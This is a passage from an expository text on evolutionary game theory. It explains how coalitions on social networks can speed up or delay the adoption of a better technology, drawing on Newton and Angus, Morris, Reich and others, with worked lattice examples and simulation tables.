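These numbers follow from the condition in the previous section, (1 + α)m + αs ≥ d, where m is the number of neighbours already on A and s is the number of partners in the switch. Here d is 9, and for a pair s is 1, so the condition is 2.7m + 1.7 ≥ 9. This requires m ≥ 2.7, so three mistakes are needed. Once three players are on A, two B users earn 6 each, and if they switch together, each gets 4 matches worth 6.8 in total.

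For groups of five, s is 4 and the condition is 2.7m + 6.8 ≥ 9, so m has to be at least 0.81 and one mistake is enough. After that mistake, each of the five earns 8 on B and would earn 8.5 on A, from matching with the person who erred and the four partners. Raising the limit on group size from two to three doesn't reduce the number of mistakes needed, though it comes close. After two mistakes, a group of three would refuse to switch because each member's payoff would fall from 7 to 6.8.

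Each mistake saved shortens the wait by a factor of about 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, agreeing in pairs shortens it roughly a hundredfold, and agreeing in fives roughly a millionfold. Newton and Angus say coalitions have a reforming effect if, as ε shrinks, the wait with them becomes vanishingly short compared with the wait without them.

They prove that this effect appears on every network if A is good enough. If α is larger than the best-connected player's number of neighbours, any two neighbours can switch as a pair and earn α each, which is more than either could earn on B. No player has to make a mistake, and all-A is the only stable state. This condition is far stricter than most networks require. In the ten-player game it requires α above 9, while 1.5 is enough for groups of seven. On a simple ring, though, the condition is exact. A group that doesn't go all the way round has a member at each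 end with only one neighbour inside the group, so no such group can make the first move until α reaches 2.

The effect also appears for any α above 1 if coalitions can be large enough. Newton and Angus prove this with the extreme case where the whole population can meet and agree, but much smaller groups are often enough. With α = 1.6, the two circles of five from the earlier sections need two mistakes in one circle and then one in the other to switch if people move individually, but none if each circle can act as a group.

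One of the real networks in their simulations records which of 22 households in a Papuan village exchanged gifts of taro, a root crop. On this network, groups sped up the move at every value of α they tried. With α = 1.6 and ε = 0.01, the average wait was 28,253 periods when households moved separately and 438 when up to four could move together. At α = 1.1, only a fifth of the runs without groups finished within 200,000 periods, while all the runs with groups finished, in just under 30,000 periods on average.

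### Where groups cannot do serious harm

Newton and Angus prove the result most favourable to Belloc and Bowles. On networks where individuals can settle in only two ways, all on A or all on B, coalitions never lengthen the wait by an order of magnitude, whatever α and k are.

A group can slow the move to A by breaking up a cluster of A users that would have survived if its members had acted separately. If no mix of A and B is stable for individuals, there are no such clusters to break up. Individuals also still get turns to act alone, so every route they could take from B to A remains open. Adding groups can therefore reduce the number of mistakes needed to get from B to A, but can't increase it.

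A fully linked population meets the condition. In a mix with i of the n players on A, each A user has one fewer A neighbour than a B user has, and each B user has one fewer B neighbour than an A user has. For the mix to be stable, both must be content with their choice, which requires α(i − 1) ≥ n − i and n − 1 − i ≥ αi. Since n − i is larger than n − 1 − i, α(i − 1) would have to be larger than αi, which is impossible.

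Rings also meet this condition, including rings where each player has several neighbours on each side. Where a long run of A users borders a run of B users, the first B user has half their neighbours on A. That is always above the threshold, so the border keeps moving.

In the journal version of their paper, Newton and Angus treat Belloc and Bowles's conjecture as partly correct, in that groups speed up coordination when everyone in the population interacts with everyone else.

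"Never by an order of magnitude" allows smaller delays, which can be sizeable. Newton and Angus simulated a ring of 256 players, each with two neighbours on either side, with ε = 0.01. The table gives the number of periods until fewer than 5% of players still used B, averaged over 20 runs.

| α | Individuals only | Groups of up to 4 | Groups of up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 41,500 | 71,005 | over 100,179 |
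| 1.6 | 41,500 | 7,176 | 9,153 |
| 2.0 | 41,500 | 1,045 | 499 |
| 3.0 | 7,006 | 964 | 466 |

For individuals the top three rows are the same problem, because a player with four neighbours needs two of them on A whenever α is between 1 and 3. When players can switch as a group, the value of α within that range matters. At α = 1.6, the two players next to someone who has moved to A by mistake can follow as a pair. Each then gets two matches worth 3.2 in total, compared with 3 from staying on B, so one mistake is enough where individuals would need two. At α = 2, any three players in a row can switch without waiting for a mistake.

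At α = 1.1, no group of up to eight can reduce the number of mistakes needed for the change, and the wait grows from 41,500 periods to 71,005. Newton and Angus suggest one reason. If the change depends on a particular player moving next, that player's turn may come up less often when larger groups are also taking turns. Such a delay is compatible with the theorem because it doesn't grow without limit as mistakes get rarer, but it is still large enough to matter in practice.

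### Joint moves in place of mistakes

In all these models, change starts with someone acting against their own interest, unless groups are large enough to start it themselves. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton 2012) instead gives more weight to joint moves that benefit those making them than to individual moves that don't.

Newton (2008), in the working version of *Coalitional stochastic stability*, criticizes how the standard model treats joint moves. Suppose two people would each lose by moving to A alone but would both gain by moving together. In the standard model, they move together only if both err at once, which has a probability of about ε², while a harmful mistake by one person has probability ε. As ε shrinks, an agreement that benefits both becomes vanishingly unlikely relative to one person's harmful mistake, which is a strange assumption about people who know each other.

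In Newton's process, some kinds of event are much rarer than others. Individual best responses are the most common. Joint moves by two people that leave neither worse off are rare, those by three are rarer still, and so on up to the whole population. Harmful mistakes by one person are the rarest. Newton then takes the limit in which each kind of event is infinitely rarer than the kind before it, and asks which states persist.

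In the ten-player game, the switch to A requires seven people to agree. This is rare, but in Newton's ranking it is still far more common than a mistake. Since all-A is a strong equilibrium, the population ends up there. For games with two players and two options, Newton proves that the process selects an equilibrium that is better for both players if one exists, and otherwise selects the risk-dominant one. The process therefore selects the better option even when it is riskier, an outcome the basic game excludes.

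Newton also uses a small example to argue that joint moves cut the waiting time. Two players get 10 each if both use A, 8 each if both use B, and nothing if they differ, and each responds to a sample of nine of the other's recent choices. If both start with B and don't coordinate, one of them has to err four times before the other's best response changes, and an error gives neither player a reason to repeat it. With an error rate of ε = 0.1, the chance of four such errors in any given four periods is about one in 10,000. If the two agree to try A once, each gets 10 instead of 8 and has a reason to do it again.

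Errors are also less likely to coincide when there are more options. If five people err and each picks an option independently at random, the probability that they all pick the same one is 1/16 with two options and 1/10,000 with ten. People who agree to switch together avoid this problem because they also agree on which option to switch to.

The time saved depends on how often groups meet, which the theory does not specify. If seven of the ten players reached an agreement once in a million periods, the population would still move about 33 times sooner than by individual mistakes at ε = 0.01. Newton expects the speed-up to be greatest in small populations where news of a successful change spreads easily. Independent mistakes are a more natural assumption for large populations.

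Sawa (2014), in *Coalitional stochastic stability in games, networks and markets*, applies the same rule to individual and joint moves. People revise their choices alone or together according to how much the change improves their payoffs, and random shocks sometimes push them into a change for the worse. The probabilities follow a logit rule, the type that Belloc and Bowles use for σ, so a move that lowers payoffs a lot is much rarer than one that lowers them a little. Sawa works out which states survive in the long run as the shocks fade.

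The ten-player game shows why the size of the loss matters. Four individuals who move to A one after another lose 9, 6.3, 3.6 and 0.9 when they move, or 19.8 in total. Six who move together lose half a unit each, or 3 in total. If each member decides separately whether to accept the loss, the logit rule makes the probability of the whole move depend on the total, so when shocks are small the group of six is far more likely to start the change than the four individuals. Newton's ranking puts every move that hurts its members last, however small the loss. Sawa's scale treats a move as more likely when the loss is smaller, which seems closer to how six friends would treat a slight and temporary inconvenience.

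In *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, Avrachenkov and Singh (2015) model randomly formed coalitions that switch strategies when all their members strictly gain, and occasionally switch by mistake. They prove that every strong equilibrium and every closed cycle (a set of states that the population moves among and never leaves) is stochastically stable. In the basic game with no limit on group size, only all-A fits either description. In games with several strong equilibria, all of them are stochastically stable, so the theorem can't be used to select among them.

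None of these authors claims that group action leads to the best outcome in every game. Newton suggests that revolutionary movements, which begin as large joint moves, often turn into something else because smaller groups within them make further deals. The working version also gives a game in which three players can reach an outcome where each has a payoff of 4. From there, two of them can move together to raise their own payoffs to 5, which leaves the third with nothing. The third player's best response then gives everyone 3. No individual or pair can gain by leaving that outcome, and all three must agree to return to 4. Agreements between two people are more common than agreements among three, so Newton's process selects the outcome where everyone gets 3.

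## The view that small groups can keep a population on the old technology

In Newton's three-player game, two players make a deal at the third one's expense and everybody ends up worse off. The basic game has no such conflict, because all the players agree that all-A is best. Newton and Angus still find that small groups can delay the move to all-A by orders of magnitude. The delay happens because people who have already adopted A, but whose neighbours mostly use B, agree to switch back together.

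Newton and Angus call this a conservative effect. Coalitions have a conservative effect if the ratio of the wait with them to the wait without them grows without bound as ε shrinks. In a footnote to a January 2013 draft, Newton and Angus concede that "reactionary" might be the better word, since the group undoes a change. They keep "conservative" because the people who go back to the old technology are the same people who switched away from it. The examples, proofs and simulation figures that follow come from their October 2013 working paper. Their 2015 journal article reaches the same conclusion.

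### Four adopters on a grid

The main example is a square lattice in which each player has four neighbours: above, below, left and right. The edges of the lattice join up, so nobody sits at a border. When everyone uses B, everyone earns 4.

Suppose first that people only decide alone and that α is below 3. A player then gains from switching to A only if at least two of their four neighbours already use it. If one player switches by mistake, they earn nothing and soon switch back, and none of their neighbours has a reason to follow.

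Two mistakes are enough to create a stable 2-by-2 block of A users if they fall on a diagonal. Two diagonally adjacent players have two neighbours in common, and if both players adopt A by mistake, each of those neighbours has two neighbours on A. The common neighbours earn 2α by switching and 2 by staying, so they switch and complete the block. Each member of the block then earns 2α and would earn 2 by switching back alone, so the block holds. It doesn't grow by itself, because each player around it has only one neighbour inside.

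One more mistake, by a player diagonally next to a corner of the block, lets the neighbours fill in a 3-by-3 block, and another leads to a 4-by-4 block. The block can also shrink after a mistake, but it has a reasonable chance of growing first. Because the block stays in place between mistakes, the total wait is the sum of the wait for two mistakes close together, which is of order 1/ε², and a series of waits for single mistakes, each of order 1/ε. When ε is small, the first wait is nearly all of the total.

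When groups of up to four can switch together and α is 1.1, the 2-by-2 block can disappear without any mistakes. Each member of the block earns 2.2. If two adjacent members return to B together, each matches two neighbours outside the block and the other returning member, and earns 3. The two who remain have one A neighbour each. They earn 1.1 and could each earn 3 on B, so they go back too.

This happens when 3 > 2α, or α < 1.5. A then needs three mistakes to get started instead of two. If the three are on a diagonal, their neighbours can fill in a 3-by-3 block that no group can break up, and single mistakes can then enlarge it. The wait is of order 1/ε³, so at ε = 0.01 the extra mistake makes it roughly a hundred times longer.

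When α is between 1.5 and 2, the pair no longer gains by leaving. Two adjacent B users along the edge of the block gain by joining it together, because each goes from 3 to 2α, so the block can grow without mistakes. At first, all four members could still go back together and earn 4 each. Once a pair has joined, the two players in the middle of the 2-by-3 block earn 3α, which is more than the 4 they could earn with B, and the other four no longer gain by leaving. Creating the original block still takes two mistakes, so the wait is of the same order as it is for individuals.

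When α is at least 2, any four players who form a square can switch together from all-B without loss or mistakes, because each then earns 2α, which is at least the 4 they earned before. At α = 2.5, each of the four gains 1 and each of their eight other neighbours loses 1. The total payoff falls by 4, but the switch starts the population moving toward all-A.

| Advantage of A (α) | Wait with individuals only | Wait with groups of up to 4 |
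|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | grows like 1/ε² | grows like 1/ε³ |
| 1.5 to 2 | grows like 1/ε² | grows like 1/ε² |
| 2 to 3 | grows like 1/ε² | does not grow |
| above 3 | grows like 1/ε | does not grow |

The lattice has two turning values (values of α at which the effect of coalitions changes). Groups slow the change below 1.5 and speed it up from 2. Some networks have only one turning value. Newton and Angus describe such a network, made of overlapping triangles, in which each player belongs to two triangles. Players acting alone need two mistakes to move a whole triangle to A. Below α = 1.5, pairs at the edge of a cluster of A users gain by going back, as they do on the lattice. Above 1.5, a single mistake is enough, because the other two members of the adopter's triangle gain by joining as a pair. At 1.5, groups therefore go from making the change much slower to making it much faster, with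 no intermediate range.

Letting groups switch together can slow a population's move from B to A. Groups leave every route from B to A open, but they can add routes back. At α = 1.1, for example, individuals cannot move forward or back from the 2-by-2 block without a mistake. A pair can move back without one, so the population can no longer stay there between mistakes.

*Rapid Evolution under Inertia* (Norman, 2007) describes the opposite case, a class of coordination games in which a cost of switching shortens the wait for the new technology by an order of magnitude. The cost keeps people in half-changed states that they would otherwise leave, so the population can change in small steps. On the lattice, flexibility hurts the new technology because it lets people leave such states.

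### Clusters that no group can break up

The 3-by-3 block survives because of the player in the middle, who has four neighbours on A and earns 4α. That player could earn at most 4 on B, so no group can persuade them to switch. The four players next to the middle each have three neighbours in the block. Since the middle player stays, each of them could match at most three neighbours on B, and already matches three on A. Each corner player has two neighbours in the block, both of whom stay, so a corner player could match at most two neighbours on B and already matches two on A.

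Newton and Angus generalise this argument with the idea of a parochial set. A set of players is parochial if the following process eventually includes every member. It starts with the members who have no neighbours outside the set, then repeatedly adds any member who has at least as many neighbours among the players already added as outside the set.

Suppose a member of a parochial set has d neighbours, of whom o are outside the set and r joined it at an earlier stage. While the whole set uses A, this member earns at least α(d − o). If the earlier members never switch to B, the member can match at most d − r neighbours on B. Since r is at least o, that is at most d − o, which is less than α(d − o). So this member never gains by switching, alone or in a group, and the same reasoning applies at every later stage.

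If a set is not parochial, some members never qualify, and each of them has more neighbours outside the set (o) than among the members who did qualify (r). Suppose the unqualified members all go back to B together while everyone outside the set uses B. Each then earns d − r, where d is its number of neighbours, compared with α(d − o) before the switch. Since o is larger than r, each of them gains if α is close enough to 1. Parochial sets are therefore the only clusters of adopters that are safe at every α and every coalition size.

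A cluster can abandon A even when its members have most of their contacts inside it. In the two circles of five from the earlier sections, each person has four neighbours in their own circle and one in the other. Suppose one circle uses A, the other uses B, and α = 1.1. Each A user earns 4.4, but if all five go back to B together, they earn 5 each. The circle isn't parochial, because everyone in it has a contact outside.

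If one of the five links between the circles is removed, one member of the A circle no longer knows anybody on B. That member gets 4.4 by staying on A and could get at most 4 by switching to B, and so stays. Without that member, the other four could also get at most 4 by switching, so the whole circle stays on A.

When α is close to 1 and groups are large enough, the population can't leave B until some parochial set has adopted A. The number of mistakes this takes therefore gives a lower bound on the waiting time. On the lattice, groups need at least three mistakes, while individuals acting alone need only two, so groups must slow the change there.

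### What one clique can do

Groups can also build clusters with fewer mistakes than individuals can, and sometimes this makes up for the clusters they destroy. Suppose the population consists of cliques of four, in which everybody knows everybody, and each person also has one contact in another clique. Let α be just above 1. Moving a clique onto A takes two mistakes if people switch individually but only one if groups can switch, because the other three members can then switch together, each earning 3α instead of 3.

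All four could still gain by switching back together. But a second mistake in a neighbouring clique, if it comes soon enough, can bring that clique over in the same way. The two people who connect the cliques then have no contacts on B, and the eight players form a parochial set. Two mistakes are enough either way, so groups have no conservative effect.

Newton and Angus's most striking example joins a square lattice to a clique of ten players. One lattice player, the connector, replaces two of its lattice links with links to two members of the clique. α is again just above 1.

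If people decide alone, A spreads across the lattice first and reaches the connector. A clique member linked to the connector has ten neighbours and needs five of them on A. The connector is one, so four other clique members must adopt A by mistake. The rest of the clique then follows. The wait for these four mistakes is of order 1/ε⁴.

With groups of up to nine, the change starts in the clique. After one member switches to A by mistake, the other nine switch together. The connector then has two of its four neighbours on A and follows. These eleven players form a parochial set, since most clique members have no neighbours outside the clique. Two more mistakes spread A further into the lattice, and single mistakes are then enough to spread it to everyone else, so the wait is of order 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, needing two fewer mistakes shortens the wait roughly ten-thousandfold.

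On the lattice alone, letting groups switch together lengthens the wait from 1/ε² to 1/ε³. Attaching a clique of ten people at one point raises the wait to 1/ε⁴ when people switch only as individuals, because a clique is so hard to convert one person at a time, but lowers it to 1/ε² when groups can switch together.

The example also bears on a debate in sociology about where innovations start. Mark Granovetter distinguished strong ties, which tend to connect people who have friends in common, from weak ties, which often don't. Some researchers thought new practices begin with central people who have many strong ties, while others thought they begin with people at the margins. In the model, both can happen on the same network. Technology A starts among the weak ties of the lattice when people decide alone, and among the strong ties of the clique when they can act together.

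Newton and Angus also point out that a single link can decide whether a conservative effect exists at all. If one network has the effect and another with the same number of players does not, the first can be turned into the second by adding or removing links one at a time, and the effect must disappear at some step. Predicting the effect from a map of real friendships would therefore require a very accurate map.

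Rewiring a few links at random rarely matters, though. On some rewired lattices two mistakes can create a parochial set, but the share of such lattices goes to zero as the population grows. On rings, groups never slow the change by an order of magnitude, and this usually remains true after rewiring.

### Large random networks

If links are completely random, a population changes technology slowly whether or not people can act in groups. Suppose each player has m neighbours picked at random from a large population. A player's neighbours are then rarely linked to each other, so the network around any one player looks like a branching tree. A small cluster of A users has members at its edge with only one A neighbour. They earn α and could earn m − 1 on B, so they switch to B unless α is at least m − 1. This puts other players at the edge, and they switch too.

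A can persist only on a closed loop, because everyone on a loop has at least two A neighbours. Random networks contain some short loops, but they are few and far apart, so A can take hold on one and spread no further. Converting a long loop takes many mistakes. Groups reduce that number a little, since a group of k can add at most k players to each mistake. With groups of four, a loop of 20 players still needs at least four mistakes. But the loops and the distances between them get longer as the population grows, so the number of mistakes needed also grows for any fixed group size. Newton and Angus prove that for any given number of mistakes, almost all sufficiently large random networks need more.

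### Simulations

The theorems describe what happens as mistakes become vanishingly rare. To see whether groups also matter when mistakes are merely uncommon, Newton and Angus simulated the process on computer-generated networks of 256 players and on five real networks. Every run started with all players on B. In each period the program picked a random group size up to the limit, chose a random player, and added neighbours until the group reached that size.

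The standard setting was the same as for the ring in the previous section. Newton and Angus stopped any run that reached 200,000 periods (two million for the Facebook network) and recorded that limit as its length, so averages that include unfinished runs are too low. Where the standard setting took too long, they raised ε from 0.01 to 0.1, ended runs when the share of players using B fell below 20% instead of 5%, and averaged five runs instead of 20.

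The square lattice gave these waiting times in the standard setting.

| α | Individuals only | Groups of up to 4 | Groups of up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | over 78,628 | over 200,000 | over 200,000 |
| 1.6 | over 78,628 | 20,265 | 43,937 |
| 2.0 | over 78,628 | 1,467 | 902 |
| 3.0 | 3,622 | 1,134 | 758 |

Groups speed up the switch at least fiftyfold at α = 2. At α = 1.1, none of the runs with groups finished, so the table shows only that groups make the wait at least two and a half times as long. Newton and Angus warn that only differences of an order of magnitude can be attributed to the number of mistakes required. Groups can also change the wait by delaying a needed player's turn, as on the ring, or by letting several players switch in one period. The slowdown at α = 1.1 is therefore consistent with the theory but does not confirm it. The theory implies a wait of millions of periods,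 far beyond the cap on the runs.

Clearer evidence comes from the runs with ε = 0.1. With α = 1.1, a lattice with a tenth of its links rewired took 7,919 periods to switch with individuals acting alone, 61,449 with groups of four and over 200,000 with groups of eight. When Newton and Angus rewired all the links, the wait rose from 13,358 periods with individuals to over 200,000 with groups of four or eight. On a scale-free network, where a few players have very many links, it rose from 8,458 to over 200,000. These gaps are large enough to treat as evidence, although each average comes from five runs and people choose at random a tenth of the time.

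Larger groups can delay the switch to the new technology more than smaller ones. On the scale-free network at α = 1.6, the wait was 5,068 periods when individuals acted alone, 11,465 with groups of four and over 200,000 with groups of eight. At α = 2, groups of either size shortened the wait from 3,669 periods to about 1,100.

Groups delay the switch to A at the start, while nearly everyone is on B, but speed it up once A has a large following. Newton and Angus also ran the lattice at α = 1.1 with each player starting on A or B at random. The average wait was then 2,245 periods when players acted individually and 1,018 when groups of eight could act together.

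The quality of the new technology also matters more when groups switch together. For individuals on the lattice, as on the ring, A spreads no faster at α = 2 than at α = 1.1. With groups of eight, raising α from 1.1 to 2 shortens the wait more than two hundredfold.

The four real networks are much smaller than most populations of interest, but people rather than programs formed their links. One records friendships among 34 members of a university karate club in the early 1970s, and another records who dealt with whom among 39 workers in a Zambian tailoring factory. The third is a fragment of Facebook with 95 people, and the fourth links 379 network scientists who had written papers together. The table gives the wait for individuals, then the wait with groups of up to four. The karate club used the standard setting and the other three used ε = 0.1, so the rows are not comparable.

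| Network | α = 1.1 | α = 1.6 | α = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 55,758; over 182,833 | 14,846; 15,008 | 4,740; 469 |
| Tailoring factory | over 87,908; over 200,000 | 2,634; 28,685 | 975; 1,791 |
| Facebook | 444,845; over 1,494,273 | 6,699; 24,165 | 2,973; 1,646 |
| Co-authors | 42,366; 37,715 | 16,947; 6,037 | 7,954; 1,885 |

The karate club follows the same pattern as the lattice. Groups slow the switch at α = 1.1, where only a tenth of the runs with groups finished, make no difference at α = 1.6, and speed it up tenfold at α = 2. In the factory, groups slow the switch at least tenfold at α = 1.6, the only slowdown in the table that clearly reaches that size, and about 1.8-fold at α = 2. In the Facebook fragment, they slow it about 3.6-fold at α = 1.6. Because of the cap, the full size of the slowdown at α = 1.1 is unknown for the karate club, the factory and the Facebook fragment.

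Groups did not slow the change in the co-author network. A plausible reason is that a joint paper connects all its authors to one another, so the network has many small cliques, and some of their members have no other co-authors. The other exception is the Papuan taro-exchange network from the previous section, where groups sped up the change at every α. Newton and Angus checked this small network directly and found that the theory also predicts a speed-up at every α.

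### How much rests on the assumptions

The players who break up the 2-by-2 block are short-sighted. At α = 1.1 they go back to B because they earn 3 there instead of 2.2, without considering that they could eventually earn 4.4 on A. Patient players might go back too. If a member who stays earns 2.2 until everybody has switched, that member loses 1.8 per period compared with being on B with everyone else, and later gains only 0.4 per period. Staying is worthwhile only if the time with everybody on A lasts at least 4.5 times as long as the wait. At α = 1.4 the loss is 1.2 and the later gain is 1.6, so patient members might well hold out. The conservative effect therefore depends more on short-sightedness when α is near 1.5 than when A is barely better than B.

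People who deal with each other repeatedly can also reward or punish one another for what they did earlier. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games*, study groups whose members can't commit to future behaviour but anticipate how today's choices affect tomorrow's. If everyone can see what everyone does, conventions based on such rewards and punishments can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than they could secure alone. Secret payments within groups can shrink that range. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, extend this work and apply it to wage transparency. Such conventions could stop early adopters from going back or stop anyone from adopting in the first place, so they do little to determine which technology wins.

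A more important assumption is that members of a group err independently when they carry out its plan. If mistakes happened while the group was deciding, all its members would err together. Newton and Angus consider a version in which this happens with probability ε and show that a conservative effect can still exist. On the network of overlapping triangles with α below 1.5, pairs at the edge can break up even a large block of adopters created by a collective mistake.

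The slowdown is less robust on the lattice. Five players in a staircase, each next to the one before, span three rows and three columns. If they all switch to A by mistake at once, their neighbours can fill in the rest of a 3-by-3 block, which no group can break up. The wait is then of order 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² when players switch individually, so groups of five speed up the change even when α is close to 1. With groups of four, two collective mistakes are enough and the slowdown disappears.

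Belloc and Bowles assume something like this when they let a firm of five deviate as often as one person does. Part of their disagreement with Newton and Angus is therefore about how often a group tries something new together without an immediate gain. Newton and Angus show that a slight correlation between members' mistakes leaves their results essentially unchanged, but the two papers assume opposite extremes of correlation, and the truth is probably in between.

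On the lattice, the turning values are the same whether groups are limited to four members or forty, provided that the grid is much wider than the group. This is because any such group has a corner member with at most two neighbours in the group, and that member won't leave all-B until α reaches 2. Newton and Angus add that limiting the distance between members, or sometimes letting several groups move in the same period, wouldn't change their general conclusions. They accept that some settings call for other rules, such as a minimum group size.

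They also assume that the network stays the same. Over hundreds of thousands of periods, people would probably change whom they deal with. Newton and Angus give this as a reason to care about waiting times, since a slow process may never reach the state that the theory predicts.

### When trust becomes a trap

Newton and Angus suggest that the conservative effect could help explain poverty traps, meaning institutions that persist although they hold back economic growth. The institution in this case is the habit of trust that lets small groups act together. Economists have described how a custom of sharing income with relatives can keep a family out of the modern economy, which can be seen as a failure to agree on a change. In Newton and Angus's model, by contrast, people stay poor because small groups readily agree to go back to the old technology. Each group that does so makes its members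 better off at once, but leaves fewer adopters from whom the new technology could spread.

The model assumes that people make decisions in groups but doesn't explain why they would. In *Maxmin, coalitions and evolution*, Newton and Naono (2025) let evolution determine how much decision making is individual and how much is collective, and study what favours each. They apply this to social dilemmas, price competition between firms and committee voting, so they don't say whether collective decision making would survive in a population choosing between technologies.

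Group formation can also slow adoption without anyone going back. *Coalition formation and the diffusion of shared goods* (2026) uses a computer simulation to study goods that people can only adopt as a group. In the simulation, people who don't join a group early on remain isolated and never adopt because they can't find partners. This differs from the lattice, where adopters go back because they have found partners. Adoption is also lower when only people within a small area can share the good.

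## The view that the network and the technology decide

On Newton and Angus's lattice, groups of four slow the move to A when A is 10% better than B and speed it up when A is twice as good. On a ring, groups never slow the move by as much as a factor of ten. Other researchers start from this dependence on the network and the technology, and ask which technologies can spread on which networks. Two of the main models leave out mistakes, so they predict who ends up on A but not how long it takes.

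### Sets that keep a technology out

In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) studies when a technology can spread from a finite number of users to everyone in an infinite population. People decide individually, each choosing the best response to what the others did in the previous period.

Cohesive sets of players can stop A from spreading. A set is p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside it. Suppose a player switches to A only when more than a share Q of their neighbours use it, where Q is the adoption threshold, equal to 1/(1 + α) in the basic game. If a (1 − Q)-cohesive set starts on B, its members never adopt A, even if everyone else does. Each member has at most a share Q of their neighbours outside the set, so none will be the first to switch.

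In the two circles of five, each person has four of their five neighbours inside their own circle. Each circle is therefore 4/5-cohesive and keeps A out whenever Q is at least 1/5, that is, whenever α is at most 4.

When people decide alone, only a cohesive set of B users can stop A from spreading. If A stops before reaching everyone, each person still on B has at most a share Q of their neighbours on A, so at least a share 1 − Q of their neighbours are still on B. The remaining B users therefore form a (1 − Q)-cohesive set, as the ten people who held out in Easley and Kleinberg's network of 17 did.

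Opolot's *Contagion, network cohesion and long run stability in evolutionary games* summarises a network by the cohesion of its most cohesive group. If the threshold is no higher than one minus that cohesion, A spreads to everyone from any starting group whose members each have at least half of their neighbours inside it. On a simple ring this cohesion is one half, because the player at the end of any run has one neighbour inside the run and one outside.

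Spread from person to person also cannot convert an infinite population if Q is one half or more. Everyone who switches then has more neighbours on A than on B, so each switch removes more mismatched links than it creates. A finite group of adopters starts with a finite number of mismatched links, so the spread has to stop. Morris finds that technologies can spread at values of Q closest to one half when interaction is sufficiently uniform across the population and the number of people within k steps of a player does not grow exponentially with k. The ring meets both conditions. The large random networks of the previous section fail the second, because the number of people within reach multiplies with every step.

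### What changes when groups can decide together

Suppose that everyone in a set S uses B and everyone else uses A. A member of S has d neighbours, of whom o are outside S. A group T within S considers switching together, and s of the member's neighbours belong to T. The condition for a joint switch from the earlier section, with the o outsiders as existing adopters, is (1 + α)o + αs ≥ d. Adding s to both sides and dividing gives

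(o + s)/(d + s) ≥ 1/(1 + α).

T can switch if all its members pass this test. Newton and Angus prove that S keeps A out if every group of up to k people within S has at least one member who fails the test. When k = 1 there are no partners, so s is zero and the condition is the same as Morris's.

A set that keeps A out must therefore be insular and contain no small group insular enough to switch by itself. The table gives the advantage A needs to spread to the second of the two circles of five when the first already uses A.

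| Largest group that can form (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets in when α is at least | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

When two people switch together, each matches the other and one outside contact and earns 2α, compared with 4 from staying. In a group of three each earns 3α, and in a group of four each earns 4α, so a group of four accepts any technology that is better at all.

Newton and Angus's condition identifies the states from which A *can* reach everybody without a mistake. Raising k never removes a state from that set, but it may lengthen the wait for A to reach everybody, as it does on the lattice.

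Reich's version starts from a list of the groups that can decide together. A set S is p-subgroup cohesive if every listed group inside it has a member with at least a share p of their links to the rest of S, outside the group. If S is (1 − Q)-subgroup cohesive, it never adopts. In the letters above, every listed group has some member for whom

(o + s)/d ≤ Q.

The denominator is d in Reich's condition and d + s in Newton and Angus's. In Reich's model, B is worth the same whatever the neighbours do, so a partner in the switch counts as much as someone who has already adopted. In the basic game, a partner counts for less, because partners who switch together also give up their match on B.

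One of Reich's examples is a network of 14 people that contains a set of ten. Each of the ten has at least half of their links inside the set, so a technology with Q = 1/2 can't spread into it one person at a time. The set contains two groups of four whose members can decide together. In one group, some member has half of their links to the other six people in the set, so the group doesn't adopt. In the other, nobody has more than a third of their links to the other six, so the group adopts. Keeping all ten from adopting would require a Q of at least two thirds.

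If two sets both block A, so does their union. Any listed group inside the union overlaps with at least one of the two sets. The overlap is also a listed group, because every subset of a listed group is, so it has a member with too many links to the rest of that blocking set to switch. Every network therefore has one largest blocking set, which may be empty. Reich proves that its members stay on B and everyone else adopts A, so the result doesn't depend on who moves first.

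### Eight people and two networks

Links in Reich's model have weights between 0 and 1, so a close colleague can count for more than an acquaintance. Everyone starts on B. In each period, a person or a listed group switches to A if more than a share Q of each member's links, by weight, would then be to A users.

In Reich's example, persons 1 to 4 are all linked to one another, and so are persons 5 to 8. Each person has one link to someone in the other group. Every link has weight 1, so 3/4 of each person's total link weight is within their own group. We call this the insular network.

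To get a looser network, Reich halves the weight of the links between persons 1 and 3 and between 5 and 7, and adds half-weight links between 1 and 5 and between 3 and 7. Each person's links still add up to 4, but the share inside their own group of four falls from 3/4 to 5/8 for persons 1, 3, 5 and 7, while it stays at 3/4 for the others. In both networks, persons 1 to 4 can decide together and persons 5 to 8 can only decide alone.

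When a technology has Q = 3/10, the first four people in the insular network adopt it together, since 3/4 of their links are to one another, which is above the threshold. Each of the others then has 1/4 of their links to A users, which is below the threshold, so adoption stops at four. In the looser network the first four also adopt together, but persons 5 and 7 then have 3/8 of their links to A users and follow. Persons 6 and 8 follow next, so all eight end up on A.

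With Q = 7/10, the first four still adopt in the insular network, because 3/4 is enough. In the looser network, persons 1 and 3 would have only 5/8, so they would refuse. Without them the other two would refuse as well, so nobody adopts.

The same steps give the number of adopters at every other threshold.

| Threshold Q | Adopters in the insular network | Adopters in the looser network |
|---|---|---|
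| below 1/4 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | 4 | 8 |
| 3/8 to 5/8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5/8 to 3/4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3/4 and above | 0 | 0 |

The network matters in only two of the five bands. In the lower of these, the first four adopt in either network, and whether the other four follow depends on the links between the two groups. In the upper one, whether the first four adopt at all depends on the links among them.

The result also depends on who can decide together. If persons 5 to 8 could also act as a group, all eight would adopt in the insular network at any Q below 3/4, and in the looser one at any Q below 5/8. The insular network would then never have fewer adopters than the looser one, so insularity holds back a low-threshold technology only where some people can't decide together.

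The payoffs of the basic game produce the same pattern in this example. The first four can switch together once α reaches 1.33 in the insular network and 1.6 in the looser one. The others follow once α reaches 3 in the insular network and 1.67 in the looser one. So the insular network has more adopters when A is only slightly better, and the looser one has more when A is much better.

### Comparing networks in general

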